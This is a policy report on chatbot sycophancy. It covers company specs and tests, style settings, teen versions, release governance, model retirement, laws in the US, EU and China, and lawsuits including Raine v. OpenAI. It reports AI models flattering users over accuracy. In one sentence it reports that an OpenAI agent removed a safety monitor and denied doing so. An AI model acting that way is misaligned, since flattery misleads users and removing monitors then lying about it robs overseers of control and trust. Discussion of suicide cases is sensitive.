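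These tests are better at finding broad lapses than failures like sycophancy, which matter most here. The set has fewer than three conversations for each point in the Spec, so a model could become noticeably more sycophantic and lose only a point or two overall. The conversations are also short and ordinary, so they would miss flattery that builds up over weeks. OpenAI has separate tests for sycophancy. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the set gives only a low-resolution view, and they don't name a score below which the company would hold a model back.

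Anthropic looked for sycophancy in 37,657 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes from the study.

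By Anthropic's own measure, Claude falls well short of the constitution on relationships, the subject where experiments have most clearly found that flattery can do harm. The classifier can make mistakes, and it had only one side of each quarrel to go on. Still, a developer can use this kind of test to find which subjects need attention, which a single score for the whole document can't show. Anthropic has also promised to be open about such gaps, for instance in its system cards, and that promise matters most when the figures are embarrassing, as they are here.

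Neither company claims that its models fully follow its document. OpenAI repeated in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Whether settings help people who are drawn to flattery

OpenAI can let users choose a manner they like instead of setting a single one for everyone. Since late 2025, users have been able to pick a style such as "candid" or "friendly", and OpenAI later let them adjust ChatGPT's warmth too. This suits people who differ only in taste. A lawyer who wants short answers and a novelist who wants a chatty collaborator can each have what they like without making the other worse off.

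Choice helps less when the people most likely to pick a setting are also the people it is most likely to harm. Suppose a million people use a chatbot that flatters by default, and 100,000 of them are strongly drawn to flattery. The company makes the default candid and offers flattery as an option. If 60% of the people drawn to flattery choose it, and 5% of everyone else, the setting has these users:

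| | All users | Choose flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly drawn to flattery | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 45,000 |

About 90% of users no longer get flattery, which is a large improvement. But flattery stops for 95% of the people who weren't much drawn to it and only 40% of those who were. People drawn to flattery were 10% of the original audience but are 57% of those who choose the flattering setting. These numbers are invented, but the same shift will happen whenever people who like flattery are also more vulnerable to it.

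Many people also can't tell which setting they need. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described a flattering chatbot as objective, so someone looking for an honest opinion might pick it. OpenAI offers a setting for warmth rather than flattery, and a warm answer can still be candid. But models that researchers trained to be warmer made more mistakes and agreed more readily with false beliefs. A company that offers warmth as a style setting should therefore test each setting for accuracy and sycophancy, as it would a new model.

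One advantage of settings is that people who are tempted by flattery can choose in advance. The man with the phone-case shop might know that he gets carried away and select the candid style while he is calm. A week later, when he is excited about a lease, the model would still point out the 300 passers-by. His earlier choice is probably closer to his considered preference than a thumbs-up mid-conversation. He could switch the setting off within seconds, so the company could offer a version that takes a day to change.

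### A version for teenagers

The company picks the setting in an age-based version. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI places people in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its age-prediction software estimates that they are under 18.

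Elgan describes the main differences. The teen version must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user, and it blocks all romantic and sexual conversations. It guides students towards a solution instead of writing the essay for them, and has tighter limits on subjects such as eating disorders. Parents who link their accounts receive alerts in some high-risk situations but can't read the conversations.

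In October 2026 Common Sense Media called the teen version "unsafe" and an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to warn them if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like the child's friend, and support learning without simply doing the homework. In testing, the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one on any of the three.

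This is a serious failure, because parents who trust the label may supervise less. It also weakens Elgan's argument that OpenAI could make the adult version safer, because the company hasn't yet shown that it can switch off the features that cause dependence. He may still be right that OpenAI leaves those features on for adults because they are profitable. The company could easily test his claim by letting adults choose the teen version's limits on pretended feelings and romance, and reporting how many did.

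### Who can stop a release

Several groups inside and around the companies can object to a launch, but most can only advise. OpenAI's model designers couldn't stop HH, the flattering update of April 2025, though the company has since promised to give their judgement more weight. Its council of outside experts on well-being can't block anything either. The council grew out of a plan OpenAI announced in August 2025 for advisers on mental health, youth development and how people use computers. All eight members opposed the adult mode, but OpenAI at first carried on with it.

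OpenAI's committees on severe risks have more formal influence but mostly consider dangers other than sycophancy. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews new models under the company's Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to management. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion, the subject closest to sycophancy, from the framework in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update.

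OpenAI's management answers to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release, under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that its concerns included chatbots' effects on people's mental health. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever held back a model. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 launch doesn't mention the committee.

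The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This gives it a great deal of power, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to correct a chatbot's tone. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's board and the company's board also had mostly the same members. Directors can use their formal powers only if they can withstand the reaction. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

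Anthropic has a similar arrangement in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees don't review launches, so they could influence the next version of Claude only through the directors they elect.

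| Body | Power over a release | Usual concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model designers | Advise | Tone, flattery and fit with the Spec |
| OpenAI's expert council | Advises | Users' well-being |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises management | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt it | Safety and security in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | Can replace the company's directors | The company's mission |
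| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects some directors | The company's mission |

The people who know most about flattery thus have the least power to stop it, and most of that power belongs to those furthest from the daily work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes with a procedure for staff to report breaches and a ban on retaliation. But Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so it would offer little help to an employee who thought a new Claude model was too eager to please.

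Letting the model designers veto a launch would give a few employees' taste too much power. It might be better to let any senior member of the team delay a launch for a week, provided they name the fault and propose a test for it. With HH, this would have delayed OpenAI's launch by a week, but if the test had confirmed the team's suspicion, management would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

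### Asking users who don't complain

Only some users bother to leave ratings, and the users who protest are those who care most. A representative panel can show what the rest think. By surveying 1,000 randomly chosen users, a company can estimate the share of all users who hold a given opinion to within about three percentage points.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried using public input to decide how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adult population. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. A small model that Anthropic trained on it did as well as a comparable model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias. Anthropic later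 added one principle from this work, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users in early 2025, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. That August it published the first results of its collective alignment project, in which more than 1,000 people from different countries compared answers to contentious questions. Their preferences mostly matched the Model Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI decided which changes to adopt. After the October 2026 revision, it invited the public to say where they disagreed with the new balance. An open invitation can bring in good ideas, but it attracts people with strong views.

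In all these projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Keeping that control is defensible when the public wants something dangerous. But a company that can ignore any answer it dislikes is still relying on its own judgement. It could keep the final decision and still give the panel more influence by publishing the results before it acts and explaining why it rejects any proposal.

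A representative panel also includes too few people from small groups to show what they think. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, as OpenAI estimated, a random panel of 1,000 would include one or two of them. Their views would barely affect the average, although they have the most to lose if OpenAI retires a model and perhaps also if it keeps one. To learn about these users, a company has to recruit more of them than a random sample would include and report their answers separately.

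A panel's results also depend on how it asks its questions. If 1,000 people had each chatted with HH for ten minutes, they would probably have liked it, as the A/B test's users did. They might have judged it differently after seeing it praise twenty strangers' bad ideas, or after living with its advice for a month. A panel that meets more than once could measure these considered preferences, much as Liang and colleagues did with shopping chatbots, but for more important advice.

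### Notice and the fate of retired models

Notice periods help the people a change will hurt, even if the change is right. Research that Wu reviews recommends that software companies announce the end of a feature, keep it running while customers move, and only then remove it. The announcement should also name a replacement. OpenAI gave no warning when it first removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

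Anthropic promises businesses at least 60 days' notice, which is less than OpenAI's usual six months for API customers. OpenAI's subscribers have no comparable guarantee. A fixed minimum for them would be easy to write and easy for outsiders to check. It would need an exception for models that prove dangerous, since nobody would have wanted OpenAI to keep HH for another three months.

A new model may not be an adequate replacement for the old one, however long people have to prepare. Wu argues that a company should therefore study how people work with a model before retiring it. A few dozen interviews might reveal that a novelist depends on the old model's dialogue, which benchmarks wouldn't show.

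In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. Its reasons included that users value particular models and that models might have interests of their own. Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which asked for more support for users attached to a particular model.

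Keeping a retired model's weights costs little and lets the company bring the model back later, but nobody can use it in the meantime. Running an old model for the public is much more expensive, because each one needs its own computing capacity and maintenance. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. For people attached to that model, this was worth more than any promise to store the weights. But Anthropic itself chose which model to keep available, and it hasn't committed to doing the same for others.

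Keeping an old model available isn't always good for users, because its faults remain. The version of GPT-4o that protesters most wanted back was sycophantic. A company could meet many of the protesters' needs by leaving such a model available for a fixed period to subscribers who already use it, while sending conversations about suicide or delusions to a safer model and telling users when it does so.

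### Where each measure would have applied

The table sets some of these measures against the launches and retirements at OpenAI that might have gone better with them.

| Step | Measure | What it could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing HH, April 2025 | Sycophancy test based on the Spec | Shown that HH broke OpenAI's own rule | The launch process had no such test |
| Approving HH | One-week hold by model designers | Given them time to prove their suspicion | OpenAI overruled them |
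| Replacing GPT-4o, August 2025 | Notice period and warmth settings | Let users move their work and keep a friendlier tone | No notice; warmth controls came later |
| Planning the adult mode, January 2026 | Advisory council with power to delay | Paused the plan until the age check improved | OpenAI carried on until March |
| Retiring GPT-4o, February 2026 | Panel with extra places for attached users | Shown who would lose most, and what might help them | OpenAI cited 0.1% daily use and gave 15 days' notice |

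## Law, lawsuits and outside audits

A company can drop its own rules when they become expensive, and if it keeps them, it may lose customers to a rival that has none. Laws and lawsuits can help with both problems. They make harmful behaviour expensive for the company even when users like it, and they can apply to every company in the market.

### How a penalty changes the calculation

In the invented market of Alder and Birch, a company raised its share from 50% to 60% if it flattered its customers and its rival did not. Suppose each point of market share is worth $30 million a year in profit, so that being the only flatterer earns an extra $300 million. If flattery also brings a 10% chance of paying $4 billion in damages, its expected cost is $400 million. Each company then does better by being candid, whatever the other does, so both keep half the market and neither pays damages.

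This works only if both companies face the penalty. If Birch doesn't, it flatters users, and Alder loses $300 million a year to it. The penalty also has to be likely enough to deter flattery. If the chance of paying it falls to 5%, the expected cost is $200 million and flattery is profitable again.

Courts award damages for serious injuries, such as a death, but seldom for flattery itself. A company can therefore remove much of its legal risk by handling suicidal users better, even if its model still overpraises everyone else's business plans. The man with the phone-case shop would probably find it very hard to recover his savings in court.

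### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California were the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. The table draws on the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and summaries by the law firms Fenwick (*New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*) and Gunderson Dettmer (*Client Insight*).

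| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Daily, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Whenever a reasonable person might think it was human |
| Suicide and self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect signs of either, and refer the user to crisis services | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing such content, including referrals to crisis services |
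| Extra duties for known minors | None | Reminders every three hours to take a break; measures against sexual content |
| Public reporting | None | Annual, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Neither law limits flattery. Both rely heavily on disclosure, which may do little to counter flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. The duties on suicide are more useful, because they apply even if a company would rather not interrupt a long conversation.

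New York's fine is too small to affect a large developer's plans. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the $15,000 fine equals roughly twelve seconds of its revenue. California's law could cost much more. If 100,000 users could each show that a single violation had injured them, the company would owe at least $100 million.

California's extra protections for minors apply only when the company "knows" that a user is under 18, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. A company that never checks ages may therefore have fewer duties to children than one that does. The law's scope is also uncertain. It exempts customer-service bots and some voice assistants, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that makers of general-purpose chatbots may not know whether their products count as companion chatbots.

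An earlier version of SB 243 dealt more directly with commercial incentives. It would have prohibited reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law contains neither measure.

On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that might foreseeably harm them in certain ways, such as by putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. That provision would have come close to a legal ban on sycophancy toward minors. Newsom thought the bill could in effect stop minors from using such chatbots at all.

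### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State officials can also apply older consumer laws to chatbots. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). They called sycophantic and delusional answers "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), they argued that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products.

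A company that received the letter can hardly claim later that it wasn't warned about the danger, though the letter created no new duty. The attorneys general also asked companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and to let outside researchers publish test results without the company's approval.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Many of these claims resemble ones that Meta settled with state officials in August.

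If the states win only on the ground of false claims, companies may make their behaviour documents vaguer. A developer that publishes a detailed promise to be candid is easier to accuse of deception than one that promises little, because prosecutors can check its conduct against the promise.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The agency can demand such information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer, but the orders didn't require them to change their products.

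The FTC's 2026 investigation is more serious. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, and issuing one does not mean it has found wrongdoing.

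### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the behaviour itself. Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. To show a breach, a regulator has to establish that:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
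- a person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 7% is $3.5 billion, which is enough to make a manager reconsider a feature that might break the ban, even if it would raise daily users by 5%.

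Ordinary flattery would probably not meet this test. A regulator would have to show that the praise impaired someone's decision, not just pleased them, and that the technique was deceptive or purposefully manipulative. A developer could reply that it didn't design the flattery, which emerged from training on users' ratings. Under the Act's preamble, a company needn't have intended the harm, but what counts as a manipulative technique is still open to argument. The ban is better suited to a companion app that begs lonely users not to leave.

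China has proposed more detailed rules. Under the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025, providers could not design human-like AI services with the goal of creating dependence or replacing human contact. They would have to remind users after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion, and have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a safety assessment.

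These duties address emotional dependence more directly than the American laws do. The same draft required chatbots to follow the state's political values, so a company could not accept one part without the other.

### The family's case in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep people talking.

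The complaint focuses on two changes to OpenAI's written standards. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's launch, the first Model Spec instructed the model to let distressed users feel heard, direct them to support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take extra care.

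The family also argues that OpenAI could see the danger. Its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents, although ChatGPT did automatically refuse some requests for copyrighted material. By the complaint's account, Adam was paying for a subscription and his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so a company that looked only at usage would have taken him for a satisfied customer.

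The suit rests mainly on two legal theories. Under strict product liability, the family doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that a defect in its product helped cause the death. California courts recognise two tests for a defective design:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way.
- **Risk and benefit:** the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible. If the design helped cause the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater.

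To prove negligence, the family has to show that OpenAI owed users reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so contributed to a foreseeable harm. They argue that a careful company would have tested for longer, checked users' ages and stopped conversations about suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn parents.

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of refusing self-harm instructions when asked single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. As the complaint argues, conversations of several turns are also an ordinary way to use ChatGPT, so these results give some support to the claim that the product was less safe than a parent would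 expect.

The evidence that OpenAI made the changes to increase engagement is weaker. The complaint describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guideline it reproduces covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Continuing to talk with a distressed person can also be good care, and a flat refusal might leave them feeling more alone. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission concerned HH, the update OpenAI released 13 days after Adam died. Altman has said that earlier versions were sycophantic too, but the family will need other evidence to show what effect flattery had in this case.

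### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission.

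In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, so the public may eventually be able to judge more of the evidence.

The hundred referrals are important but don't settle the case, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then help with a suicide plan a few messages later. The earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle it either, because the test under California law is whether the product was a substantial factor in the death, and a death can have several such factors. But OpenAI is right that a jury needs the whole record, and nobody can say with confidence what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

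The family wants the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. This might have protected Adam, but it could also cut off people who find it easier to admit suicidal thoughts to a chatbot first. A rule requiring ChatGPT to connect users directly with a human counsellor would fit the evidence better.

### Where the other cases stand

In February 2026, California's courts coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, in a single San Francisco proceeding, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One judge handles the shared questions before trial, such as whether GPT-4o was defective. These questions may take some time to resolve, since the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

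| Case | Alleged harm | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, California | Suicides and other mental health harms | Lead lawyers appointed, August 2026; four more suits filed in October |
| Federal suit against OpenAI | Two deaths in a murder-suicide | Judge refused to pause it, April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Killing of a bystander | OpenAI asked for dismissal; widow opposed this in October 2026 |
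| First wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini | A user's suicide | Filed March 2026 |
| First suit against Character.AI | A 14-year-old user's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |

The Florida shooting case raises the question of what developers owe people outside the conversation. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts agree, developers will have less legal reason to consider third parties, who can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot.

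Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, also filed the suit against Google, so one of OpenAI's rivals now faces the threat of legal liability too. If plaintiffs sued only OpenAI, the company would have more reason to fear that being careful would lose it customers.

In May 2025, before Character.AI's developer settled, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims against it proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chats. Because the case settled, no higher court will review her reasoning in it. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow her ruling.

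Website owners can often defeat such suits under Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that this protection doesn't cover OpenAI, because the company itself publishes what ChatGPT writes. Recent cases against social media companies also suggest that juries will accept claims about harmful design. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

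### Who audits chatbots from outside

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt. An audit could find the fault earlier, but researchers and charities run most outside tests of sycophancy and emotional reliance, and they have no power over a model's release.

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, used government funding to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to questions about suicide. Clinicians rated how dangerous it would be to answer each of 30 questions directly, and researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times. The chatbots avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. On the day the Raines sued, Fortune (2025) reported that the study had found a need for "further refinement". The researchers asked each question separately, so they couldn't detect whether safeguards weaken over a long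 conversation.

Spiral-Bench, a public test by the independent developer Sam Paech, addresses that gap. A model talks for 20 turns with a simulated user who is prone to delusions, and another model scores how much the first one flatters the user, pushes back or encourages false beliefs. Twenty turns is short compared with months of daily use, and a simulated user can't form an attachment. Common Sense Media tests whether products for teenagers do what their makers promise, which is closer to what a parent needs to know.

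In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, though neither could stop the other from selling a model that failed. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. Competitors have the skill to run demanding tests and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have a reason to choose tests on which their own models do well.

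The EU has come closest to making audits compulsory. Its 2025 code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation among the main risks that developers must assess, and says they should generally use independent evaluators as well as internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. But it focuses on large-scale manipulation, which might not include a model slightly over-praising millions of business plans.

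The audit requirement that California dropped would have been more useful to customers. Companies would have had to publish a summary of the results free of charge, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. But the audit would have checked whether companies met the bill's requirements, not how often a chatbot agreed with a user who was wrong.

The FTC could require audits as part of a settlement, as it has done in privacy cases, but such audits can miss violations. A 2012 order required Facebook to hire independent assessors, who approved its privacy controls while the company was breaking the order. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. A company that chooses and pays its auditor, and helps define the test, may get a favourable report without changing much.

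A better audit of sycophancy would test the chatbot in long conversations with its memory switched on, using false claims and bad plans kept secret so the developer couldn't train for them. The auditor would publish the result before launch. A regulator could require the company to explain in public why it was releasing a model with a poor score, without banning every such model. That requirement would have made HH much harder to approve.

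### Objections to regulating how models answer

The US Constitution's First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech, which may include the words chatbots produce. OpenAI has raised this defence in the Florida shooting case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway wasn't ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported.

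Other courts may not share her doubt, and it doesn't answer the whole objection. Users also have a right to receive information, and a novelist may need a chatbot to write a convincing manipulator. The best reply is to regulate features that don't depend on an opinion, such as age checks, crisis referrals and targets for time spent. A law against "flattery" would be much harder to defend, because officials would have to decide which praise was undeserved.

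Officials may also use such powers for political ends. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened four AI companies under consumer-protection law because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism. That month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A general law against misleading answers would give future officials a similar way to pressure developers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has shown that a government can punish a developer for resisting it.

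This is a good reason to write narrow duties and let courts review them, but not to go without rules altogether. Officials can pressure companies without any new law, and the Missouri case relied on an old one. Published tests would also help. If an attorney general claims a model is sycophantic, other people should be able to run the same test with the politics reversed.

A law can also preserve a poor standard long after researchers have found a better one. Nobody has shown that a reminder every three hours is more useful than one every hour, or than none. Companies may add the reminder, treat it as proof of care and stop looking for something that works. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a method, and by reviewing the rule after a few years. SB 243's annual reports could support such a review, although they give the number of crisis referrals without showing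 whether the referrals helped anyone.

Compliance costs are a heavier burden for a small firm than for OpenAI. A start-up with five employees may not be able to afford a lawyer to find out whether its language tutor legally counts as a "companion", let alone an audit. Expensive rules could therefore leave customers with fewer alternatives, and large developers with less competition may listen to customers less. Exempting small firms is also risky, because a little-known companion app can harm a lonely user as badly as ChatGPT can. It would be fairer to require basic crisis safeguards from every firm and audits only from services with many users, as China's draft did.

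Competing state laws add to the cost. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. An executive order can't repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. A single national standard would be simpler for companies of every size. But if Congress removed the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, a company that adds safeguards would no longer be assured that it won't lose customers to one that doesn't.
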